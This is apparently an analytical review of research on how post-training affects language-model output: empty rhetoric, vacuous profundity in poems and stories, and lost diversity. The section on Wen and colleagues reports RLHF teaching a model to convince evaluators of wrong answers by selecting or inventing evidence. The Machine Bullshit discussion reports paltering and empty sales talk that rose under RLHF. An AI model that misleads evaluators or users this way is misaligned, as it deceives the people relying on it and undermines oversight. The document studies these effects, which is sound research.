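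Some replies must have contained empty rhetoric before the added round, because otherwise the regression could not have estimated its effect. So this round strengthened an existing tendency, which the models could have learned in pretraining or earlier post-training. The reported error bars come from five rounds of evaluation, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Liang and colleagues repeated the training.

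### Can raters recognize emptiness?

To check the LLM judge, the researchers asked people to label replies to 30 BullshitEval scenarios. Ten people decided whether each reply contained a given fault. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. If half of all votes are "empty", an alpha of 0.18 means that two raters agree about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

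One person's rating of whether a reply is empty is very unreliable (α = 0.18). Averaging the ratings of ten people raises the reliability to about 0.69, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, kα / (1 + (k − 1)α), where k is the number of raters. For empty rhetoric, the judge agreed with the majority of raters on 21 of 30 replies (70%). It agreed on every reply where at least 80% of the raters agreed with each other, but the paper doesn't report how many such replies there were.

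In a further study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their own view, and 96% of their answers on empty rhetoric agreed with the judge. *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that the reasoning probably influenced them. The result shows that people accept the judge's explanations, but it doesn't show that they would find the same replies empty unprompted.

Low agreement doesn't by itself undermine the comparison. Random mistakes that the judge makes equally often before and after RLHF shrink the measured difference, and researchers can correct for them. Mistakes that depend on a reply's style are more serious. If RLHF makes replies more enthusiastic, a judge that confuses enthusiasm with emptiness would find more empty rhetoric after RLHF even if the replies had no less content.

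The judge's prompt also listed all four faults together, so a blatant falsehood in a reply may have led the judge to apply the other labels too. Longer replies have more chances to contain an empty sentence, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length. Human raters checked the judge only on BullshitEval, but the largest rise was among the shopping assistants.

A rise of about 40 points is too large to dismiss, and the examples clearly show the change in tone. But the exact figure is unreliable, and a modest bias in the judge could explain the rises of 6 to 10 points on the other two sets.

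### Sales talk and pseudo-depth

*Machine Bullshit* counts pseudo-profound text as empty rhetoric, but the category is much broader, and most of the examples are sales talk. A salesperson praises a particular object to sell it, and the customer knows roughly why. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is not a recommendation for anything, yet it seems to reveal something about reality. Praise for a car's charm probably wouldn't seem deep by the criteria Cova and colleagues found in people's use of the word, because it hardly concerns an important matter and few readers would stop to think about it.

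Empty rhetoric could therefore become more common without any increase in vacuous profundity. The judge's criteria would also work badly outside shopping, because they include "actionable insights", which both empty rhetoric and good poems lack.

The reward probably made the assistants write like salespeople. The same method might have produced pseudo-depth if the simulated customer had been a grieving person choosing between two letters of condolence, but neither study tried anything like this.

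### Convincing people of wrong answers

An earlier experiment avoids two weaknesses of the shop study by identifying its starting model and testing the result on people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) began with the base version of Llama 2 7B, used SFT to teach it to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and then applied RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and earned more for judging correctly.

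RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. With a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. With a reward model trained on ordinary users' votes between chatbots, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A reward can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, even if the reward doesn't come from a sales setting.

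The model did this by selecting or inventing evidence and by arguing consistently for a false conclusion. Those are faults of content that an evaluator with enough time and the passage at hand could find. Wen and colleagues had an answer key for every question, so they could count the mistakes. A similar experiment on vacuous profundity would need a reliable way to decide which sentences are empty.

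Later work using the shop method has also examined only definite claims. The version of *RLHS* that Liang, Hu and colleagues published in 2026 adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In both, RLHF again raised satisfaction while lowering utility, but the researchers did not count empty rhetoric.

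## Poems and random numbers from Llama 3.1 and its tuned versions

Pseudo-depth is more likely in a short poem than in a conversation about televisions. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people compare poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 with poems by its tuned versions. The base model's best poems seemed the most original, but people usually preferred other poems. An original line can still be empty, so this doesn't establish which model writes more vacuous profundity. When the same models generated random numbers, tuning exaggerated a bias that the base model already had.

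### The poetry contests

All the models in the study share one base model, so differences in pretraining can't explain the results. Three of the four tuned versions are from the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 series: one after SFT, one after DPO and one after a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Instruct model, which went through SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (training on the best of several answers the model wrote).

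For the poems, West and Potts used the 70-billion-parameter models, which were better at the task than the 8-billion-parameter ones. GPT-4 supplied ten everyday topics, and each model wrote four-line poems until 20 had the right length. Paid online participants then judged poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with five poems on each topic from each of the base model, Meta's Instruct model and the complete Tülu 3. They saw two poems at a time and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. Each of the 12 combinations of topic and question had 15 poems and 60 comparisons, for a total of 720 comparisons.

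A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into rankings. In the standard version, each poem has a strength s, and

P(poem i beats poem j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A poem with a strength of 2 therefore beats a poem with a strength of 1 two times out of three. The poem with the highest estimated strength wins the contest. The three models won these numbers of contests:

| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
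|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 (complete) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Preference for a poem had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with its pleasantness and −0.08 with its originality. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. West and Potts suggest that tuned models write pleasantly because their training depends on the preferences of annotators, who prefer pleasant text.

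If the three models were equally likely to win each contest, the base model would have a (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, chance of winning all four originality contests. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but four contests are too few to show how large the base model's advantage is. Its true chance of winning such a contest could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence on pleasantness is much weaker, since a model with a one-in-three chance of winning each contest would win none of four about 20% of the time. One preference win out of four is close to what chance would produce.

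The individual contests are noisy too. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons, so even if all 15 were equally good, the luckiest would usually win six or seven of its eight. A model can also win with one striking poem and four terrible ones. West and Potts chose this design because people tend to judge art by its best examples, which is a reasonable way to measure originality. But vacuous profundity should be measured by how often a model writes it, and a winning poem is little evidence of that.

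### Which poems are emptier?

The coffee poem that won on originality came from the base model and opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". Adenosine is a chemical that builds up in the brain during the day and makes people sleepy, and caffeine blocks its receptors. The line gets the chemistry wrong, since caffeine doesn't wrap adenosine, but it is specific enough for a reader to correct.

One of the tuned coffee poems ends with "In every sip, the day we lace". This could mean that coffee drinkers add a stimulant to their day, which is trivial, or it could be there for the rhyme. Of these two poems, the tuned one is emptier. (The paper attributes it to Meta's Instruct model in one place and to Tülu 3 in another, so all that's certain is that a tuned model wrote it.)

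Other lines from the coffee and sleep poems suggest a less tidy picture:

| Line | Model | Plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" | Base | Caffeine interferes with a chemical that makes people sleepy |
| "Bridging the gap twixt heaven and hell" | Base | None |
| "Lifting fog from weary eyes" | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Coffee makes tired people more alert |
| "A realm where night transcends to fulfill" | Tülu 3 | None |

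The line about heaven and hell comes from a poem about sleep that never explains what the gap is or how sleep bridges it. In the Tülu 3 line, also about sleep, neither "transcends" nor "fulfill" has an object, so a reader can't tell what night goes beyond or what it fulfills. Both lines sound grand and make no definite claim. The base model wrote one of them, but this is only slight evidence against the creation hypothesis, because Llama 3.1 may have learned from text by earlier chatbots.

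People preferred Tülu 3's coffee poem, which ends with "Awake to the world, embrace it all". This is close to the resonant but empty last line that tuned models are notorious for. However, the three lines before it are mostly about beans, brewing and aroma, and people judged the whole poem, so they may have liked it despite the ending.

The Instruct model's poems are repetitive. All five of its coffee poems contain the phrase "lifting fog", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". This looks like mode collapse, but the fog metaphor is a cliché with a clear meaning. None of the base model's five sleep poems begins with "Softly", but with so few poems, its true rate could be as high as 45%, so we can't tell whether tuning created this pattern or amplified it.

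### Originality and depth

The base model probably did better in the originality contests because the tuned models were repetitive. Ten of the 15 poems on each topic came from tuned models, and almost any other poem would seem original next to several about soft darkness. The sleep poem that won on originality reads like ordinary Victorian verse, addressing "Sweet sleep" and admiring "thy receding power".

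Readers can also find a poem creative without finding it clear. In *Beyond the words*, Chaudhuri, Pickering and colleagues (2024) had 129 people rate 36 English poems for creativity, clarity, surprise, aesthetic appeal and the strength and pleasantness of the feelings they evoked. The main predictors of creativity were aesthetic appeal, surprise and pleasantness of feeling, not clarity. An odd line with no meaning could score well on all three predictors.

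Professional writers are less likely to mistake nonsense for originality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 of them read passages of fiction by people and language models. They judged whether each of 2,783 expressions made sense by itself, fit the passage and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. For the quarter of expressions with the rarest word sequences, about 91% of judgments were "not creative". The writers judged that an expression made no sense by itself in only 3% of the cases where they judged it original.

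That result makes it less likely that the base model won because its poems were meaningless. The poetry contests differed, though, in that participants had to choose one of two poems and couldn't answer that neither made sense.

Two of the examples from Saakyan and colleagues resemble vacuous profundity. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute, wrote "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", and a writer objected that the line confuses the act of weaving with the threads. Another passage suddenly mentions sacrifice at the end, with no context to make the word meaningful. The expression made sense by itself but not in the passage, so raters judging whether endings are vacuous would need to see the whole text. For OLMo 2, but not for the human authors, expressions with rarer word sequences were less likely to fit their passages. The study did not compare base models with tuned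 ones, so it doesn't show whether a particular stage of training causes the problem.

Under a different definition of originality, tuning can increase it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the share of a model's five-word sequences that were absent from its training data. When OLMo 7B wrote single lines of poetry from instructions, this share was 41% for the base version and 71% for a version tuned with SFT and DPO. An LLM judge also scored the tuned model's lines higher for quality (0.62 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1), which covered following the instructions, coherence, grammar and use of literary devices.

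This is consistent with the poetry contests. A model could write the same new line in every poem, and each copy would be far from the training data even though readers would soon find it stale. A high score on this measure doesn't imply depth either, since randomly shuffled buzzwords would also score high.

### Poems that didn't make the cut

West and Potts kept only responses that they could parse as four-line poems, and they don't report how many they discarded. The discarded share was probably much higher for the base model, which may continue a request instead of carrying it out. West and Potts also note that the base model's instructions may have been worded slightly differently.

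Filtering of this kind can change the measured rate of vacuity in either direction. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 responses, of which 200 are four-line poems, and 20 of those poems are vacuous. The rate among the poems is 10%. If 320 of the other 800 responses are vacuous, the rate among all responses is 34%. If the other 800 are plain lists of writing exercises and none are vacuous, it's 2%. A tuned model that nearly always writes four-line poems would have almost the same rate with or without the filter. Comparing the filtered poems would therefore cover nearly everything the tuned model wrote but only an unusual fifth of the base model's responses.

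Whether failures count can reverse the result of a comparison. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave 100 creative writing prompts to Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, including the Tülu 3 and Instruct versions. Instead of discarding bad responses, they had an LLM judge score the quality of each response and the similarity of pairs. The diversity of a pair was

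V₁ × V₂ × (1 − S),

where V₁ and V₂ are the quality scores and S is the similarity, all between 0 and 1. Suppose two base responses each have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1, while two tuned responses have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6. Ignoring quality, the base pair is more diverse, by 0.9 to 0.4. Once quality counts, the tuned pair is ahead by 0.26 to 0.08.

The actual results reversed in the same way. Tuned models were much less diverse than base models when quality was ignored (a Cohen's d of −3.60) and much more diverse when it was taken into account (1.50). The judge may rate impressive but empty prose highly, in which case weighting by quality would reward that prose.

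### Why tuned models choose 7

The random-number task avoids most of these difficulties because the right behavior is known exactly and only a small fraction of responses were unusable. West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models slightly favored 7. The tuned models favored it far more, and Meta's Instruct model chose it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how unequal the frequencies are, was roughly ten times as high or more for the tuned models as for the base models.

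People also tend to choose 7 when they try to pick a number at random. A plausible explanation is that the base model learned this tendency from human text and tuning then exaggerated it. The amplification hypothesis predicts that vacuous profundity develops in the same way.

The pattern is less consistent when a model has to produce ten numbers in a row. The chi-squared values for these sequences, where lower means closer to equal frequencies, were:

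| Size | Base | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 (complete) | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| 70 billion | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |

Among the larger models, all three Tülu versions had more equal frequencies than the base model, but this was partly because they repeated numbers less often, which made their sequences less random. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and a sequence with none occurs about once in 650 tries. The base models most often produced three repeats, whereas every tuned model most often produced none.

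This reversal shows that a single count can misrepresent a habit. For example, a tuned model might use fewer buzzwords than its base model but end more of its answers with a vacuous sentence.

### Randomness crystallization

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (June 2026), Samanta, Holtzman and West compare this narrowing to a liquid turning into a crystal. In their account, a base model can produce many different distributions of answers, depending on the prompt. SFT makes it settle on one of them, the "seed", and later training sharpens that distribution.

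They tested this on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime number, with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. For each task, they started the model's answer in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. A base model might give 7 most often after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, the distribution of answers was nearly the same whatever the opening, and it was close to one that the base model had produced with one of the 100 openings.

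DPO and the final stage of training then moved more probability onto the seed's most likely answers. To measure this, Samanta and colleagues took the smallest set of answers that made up at least 90% of the seed distribution and added up the probability each model gave to that set. Suppose the seed for a die roll mostly produces 3, 4 and 5, and the base model gives those numbers a total probability of 60%, averaged over all openings. If the final model gives them 86%, the ratio of the two is 1.43. The average ratio was 1.43 for OLMo 2 and 1.28 for Tülu 3. In one task, choosing an integer from 1 to 500, the probability did not concentrate this way.

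Samanta and colleagues identified the seed after the fact, by searching the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the SFT model's answers, so their result doesn't show that the base model's leanings predicted where the tuned models settled. With 100 candidates, a fairly close match is likely even if SFT doesn't select anything from the base model. They also found that a seed from one model family matched the tuned answers of the other, which suggests that the two families share some leanings, but they chose that seed by its closeness to the other family's SFT answers too. A prediction would require naming the seed before looking at any tuned model, which they list as future work.

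The finding that SFT makes the opening irrelevant doesn't depend on how the seed was chosen, and it may be the finding most relevant to vacuous profundity. If SFT weakened the influence of context on closing lines as it did on random numbers, a sermon and an email about parking could end with the same kind of aphorism, as the amplification hypothesis predicts. However, the 100 openings all introduced an answer to the same request, so they differed much less than a sermon and a parking email do.

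In the task closest to stock profound phrases, Samanta and colleagues asked the models for one-word metaphors involving time. None of their 100 openings yielded a base distribution that could serve as the seed, so there is no evidence that the tuned models' most common metaphors were already common in the base model. They instead used the average SFT distribution as the seed and found that DPO and the final stage again concentrated probability on the words it favored.

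Unlike dice rolls, phrases have no short list of possible values, so researchers could sort closing lines into a few types, such as practical advice, plain sympathy and empty aphorism, and measure how the mix changes with the opening at each stage of training. If closing lines behaved like random numbers, SFT would largely determine which types the model uses, and preference tuning would make the most common type even more common. The effect of preference tuning on empty aphorisms would then depend on how common they were after SFT.

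## Where variety is lost in Olmo 3's post-training

In the random-number experiments, SFT determined which answers a model favored, and later training strengthened that preference. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for a similar loss of variety in ordinary answers, including short stories, from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The stories became much more alike after post-training, and most of the change occurred by the end of SFT. The study didn't measure whether the stories also became emptier, and its results don't settle the question.

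Researchers have tried for some years to find where in post-training variety is lost. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models but gave less diverse outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* then measured diversity after each tuning step and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected different kinds of diversity. Other studies have attributed the loss to DPO, the reward step or SFT, depending on the task. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method.

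### Three routes from one base model

The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's training data and a checkpoint after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base model and 12 checkpoints trained from it along three routes.

The Think models reason in steps before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then go through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model after SFT and uses about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models. DPO and reinforcement learning follow. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for math, code, following instructions or a general mix.

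Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summarizing news to writing stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts. For the Think models, only the final answers counted, not the reasoning before them.

### Four measures of variety

The main measure is semantic diversity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity across all 120 pairs of 16 answers.

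The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an "effective number of modes". It is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, each divided by 16, the number of answers. If eight answers are copies of one text and eight are copies of an unrelated text, the score is 2. But 16 different stories with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair score about 2.7, so a score of 2.7 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has only two or three plots.

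Lexical diversity concerns wording. It pools the 16 answers and counts the different sequences of n tokens, for n from 1 to 5. For each n, the score is

U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T)),

where U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number of sequences and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. When T is much smaller than V, the denominator is close to T, so the score is roughly the share of sequences that are not repeats.

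To measure logical diversity, a classifier compares sentences at the same position in two answers and estimates the probabilities that one implies the other and that they contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the two probabilities, so a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs implication. This is the only measure that deals with claims, but it can't identify vacuous ones, because a vacuous sentence implies and contradicts little, as does a clear sentence about something else.

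Averaged over the 15 tasks, semantic diversity changed as follows, in percent of the base model's level:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model. This SFT started from a Think model that had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and it raised that figure to 62%. DPO then removed much of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think models because SFT had left them little variety to remove.

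### Stories that vary mainly in wording

Story writing is the task where vacuous profundity is most likely to appear. The results for each checkpoint were:

| Model | Semantic diversity | Effective modes | Lexical diversity | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 97% |
| Think after DPO | 0.21 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98% |
| Think (final) | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97% |
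| Instruct after SFT | 0.28 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93% |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.23 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Instruct (final) | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.52–0.55 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

For stories, DPO made little difference on either route, unlike in the average over all tasks. It removed 6% of the base model's semantic diversity on the Think route and 9% on the Instruct route. The more varied SFT data raised semantic diversity only from 0.24 to 0.28. The study does not connect variety with depth, but if the two rose and fell together, these results would point to SFT as the likely main cause of lost depth and preference tuning as a minor one.

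The tuned models wrote stories with similar content in varied words. This could happen whether tuning made the stories more or less vacuous. Suppose each model writes 16 stories about a lighthouse keeper. If tuning made the stories emptier, the base model's might involve a shipwreck, a murder or a visit from a brother, and mostly stop without a moral. The tuned model's would all follow a lonely keeper coming to terms with a loss, and each would end with a new variation on "The light remembers what the sea forgets." If tuning made the stories less empty, several of the base model's might digress into remarks about eternity, each on a different theme, while the tuned model's would all describe, in fresh words, how the keeper repairs the lamp before a storm. In both cases, semantic diversity would fall and lexical diversity would rise.

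The stories' endings may not have affected the semantic score. Karouzos and colleagues used the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default cuts off a text after its first 384 word pieces. The stories averaged about 700 words across the 13 models. Unless the researchers changed that setting, the score compares the stories' beginnings and leaves out their last lines, where an empty aphorism is most likely.

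Logical diversity is also inconclusive. It was 1.16 for the base model's stories, 1.12 for the final Think model's and 1.02 for the final Instruct model's, so the Instruct stories contradicted one another least. That could be because they made fewer definite claims or because they agreed more about what happened.

The tuned stories' wins came from an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which compared them with the base model's stories in both orders. The tuned stories probably were better. But a base model's story may trail off or change the subject, so a tuned story could beat it without being very good. Some LLM judges also reward nonsense that sounds literary, so an empty ending may not have counted against a story.

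### What low-temperature sampling does to the base model

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 to treat them all alike. The recommended settings for the base model are a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. Both combinations narrow the output, but in different ways. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, while top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach the given total probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, the study's settings change these to 91% and 9% and keep both tokens, while the recommended settings keep only the first.

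In a check, the base model wrote more varied stories with the recommended settings, with a semantic diversity of 0.59 instead of 0.54 and 7.9 effective modes instead of 6.9. So the main comparison slightly understates how much semantic variety the tuned models lost.

The settings matter more for wording. The base model's lexical diversity was 0.36 at the recommended settings but 0.23 at those in the main comparison, probably because base models tend to get stuck in loops at low temperatures. A 1,000-word story that doesn't repeat itself for 200 words and then repeats one 20-word sentence 40 times has only about 220 distinct five-word sequences out of 996, or 22%. Part of the rise in lexical diversity after SFT may therefore come from the end of looping rather than from richer wording. Looping is unlikely to explain all of the rise, since 0.36 is still less than half of the tuned models' 0.80.

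Loops would also distort the share of sentences judged vacuous, because a base model's score could depend heavily on which sentence it happened to repeat. If the sentence is an aphorism, a single lapse counts 40 times, and if it is plain, the repetition lowers the share. Judging each story once and putting looping stories in a separate category would avoid this.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing right ones

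Some of the lost variety may have been variety among wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity for all 16 answers and for the correct ones only, to separate the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among the right ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, diversity across all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop among correct answers is about 70% of the overall drop, and the other 30% comes from the removal of mistakes. The paper's summary puts this share at 57–64% for math, presumably because it averages over models differently. The share was 83% for following formatting instructions but less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers.

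The split is imperfect because it requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. The base model got only about half of its GSM8K answers right, so its correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems. Still, the split shows that the same fall in diversity can be mostly harmful on one task and mostly harmless on another.

Nobody has made such a split for depth, because stories have no answer key. Each ending would have to be labeled as vacuous or not. If tuning mainly removed vacuous endings, diversity would fall overall but hold steady among the endings with content. Win rates can't replace the label, since a judge can prefer one of two empty stories. The raters in *Machine Bullshit* agreed little better than chance on which replies were empty. With a reliable label, researchers could count the vacuous endings at each stage and wouldn't need to measure diversity.

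### How far the loss can be traced to a cause

The paper's abstract concludes that "data composition" determines the collapse in diversity, but elsewhere the paper says more cautiously that the two vary together, which is all the design supports. Think and Instruct differ in their SFT data, their preference pairs, and the starting point for SFT. Retraining a model that has already narrowed may not have the same effect as training a base model on the same data. Separating these factors would require training the base model directly on the Instruct data and then giving both models the same DPO. The study also covers only one model size and one training run for each route.

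Karouzos and colleagues did test one other difference, the reasoning that Think models write before answering. When they suppressed it, average diversity stayed low, and the diversity of the stories rose only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25. The narrowing therefore doesn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning when it answers.

The RL-Zero result is easier to interpret because these models were trained directly from the base model. Their stories were as varied as the base model's and won about half of the comparisons with it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to have little effect on storytelling, so it probably doesn't teach a model to end stories with aphorisms.

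SFT is harder to interpret because other models generated much of the data. The Think models learned from two teacher models, and the Instruct models learned from GPT models, among others. All of these teachers had already been post-trained. If vacuous endings first appeared in Olmo 3 after SFT, the model might be imitating a habit its teachers learned from preference tuning. Checkpoints can show when a habit enters one model, but not which kind of training first produced it.

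### Repetition across models and in base models

Models from different developers also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto is nearly vacuous, though not because two models wrote it.

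These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas usually are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they sorted the ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The embedding models differ, so these thresholds don't carry over to Olmo 3's stories, but the same caution applies.

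Labels are more informative than embeddings here. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to, and 90% of the answers in Jiang and colleagues' data mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so nobody can tell whether the models overuse the comparison without human answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A human baseline for vacuous profundity could easily have the same problem.

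The preference for the river metaphor may also already exist in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got widely varied comparisons, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, base Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and base Olmo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85%. A few added words produced much of the narrowing that people associate with tuning. Some of the drop in variety between Olmo 3's base model and its SFT checkpoints may likewise come from prompting the tuned models as assistants. The added words could also evoke chatbot text from the pretraining data, though.

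Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned base Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, adding one metaphor for each of five topics. When they added the metaphor the model already favored, it appeared in 48–92% of answers. When they added an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn it. They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because the model did learn the odd metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Real SFT datasets have millions of examples and could contain thousands of similar closing lines. The experiment makes it plausible that SFT amplifies vacuous profundity, but it doesn't rule out that SFT introduces it.

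### What other open checkpoints add

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared only base and finished models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found that stories beginning "Once upon a time" were substantially less varied in the finished models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used Olmo 2's open checkpoints to measure diversity after each stage of post-training. It measured how improbable each new answer was to a language model that had the previous answers in its context, without using embeddings. With answers of matched length, diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

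However, a base model's variety isn't necessarily the right standard, because it can exceed that of human writing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four 32-billion-parameter Olmo checkpoints the openings of human stories and compared their continuations with the originals. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's style varied six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. After SFT it varied 0.84 times as much as the human writers', and after DPO about half as much. Emotion also went from above the human level to below it. A classifier found conflict in about 20% of the human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human writing, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's.

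Li and colleagues didn't ask readers to judge the stories, and a sentence's neutrality doesn't show whether it has content. They also note that they can't tell from their design which data or rewards caused the changes. But they cut the stories at four points, the last 90% of the way through, so each continuation from there is an ending that can be compared with a person's ending to the same story. Counting the vacuous endings at each checkpoint would come much closer to the missing measurement than any diversity score.

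## Grammar and style in base and instruction-tuned Llama 3

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave models the openings of thousands of human texts and compared the models' continuations with what the people wrote next. The base versions of Llama 3 used many grammatical constructions about as often as people did. The Instruct versions, which Meta had put through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, overused several constructions typical of dense, formal prose. Some of these can make a sentence sound important, but none is evidence that the sentence is empty.

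### The same text, continued seven ways

The main corpus started with 12,000 texts in six genres: academic papers, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. Reinhart and colleagues took roughly the first 1,000 words of each text and had six models continue the first half. Four were the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base versions. If any model refused or wrote fewer than 100 words, the researchers dropped that text for all six. This left 8,290 texts, each with one human and six machine continuations.

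They then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how English varies between genres. A present participial clause is an "-ing" clause like the first part of "Stuffing his mouth with cookies, Joe ran out the door". Nominalizations are nouns like "development" and "robustness", made from verbs or adjectives. An agentless passive, such as "the model was fitted", leaves out who did it. The model columns show each rate as a percentage of the human rate:

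| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 tokens | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Coordinated pairs ("nouns and verbs") | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 83% | 104% | 150% |
| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |

The first three rows fit the amplification hypothesis, at least for grammar. The base model used these constructions at close to the human rate, and the Instruct version used them far more. GPT-4o used half as many agentless passives as people did, but tuning hardly changed Llama's rate, so there is little reason to attribute GPT-4o's low rate to tuning.

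Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning trains models in an "informationally dense, noun-heavy style". Tuned Llama does use more nouns than its base model, but no more than people do, although more of its nouns are abstract nominalizations. The kinds of noun they counted add up to about 258 per 1,000 tokens for people, 242 for the 70B base model, 254 for its Instruct version and 284 for GPT-4o.

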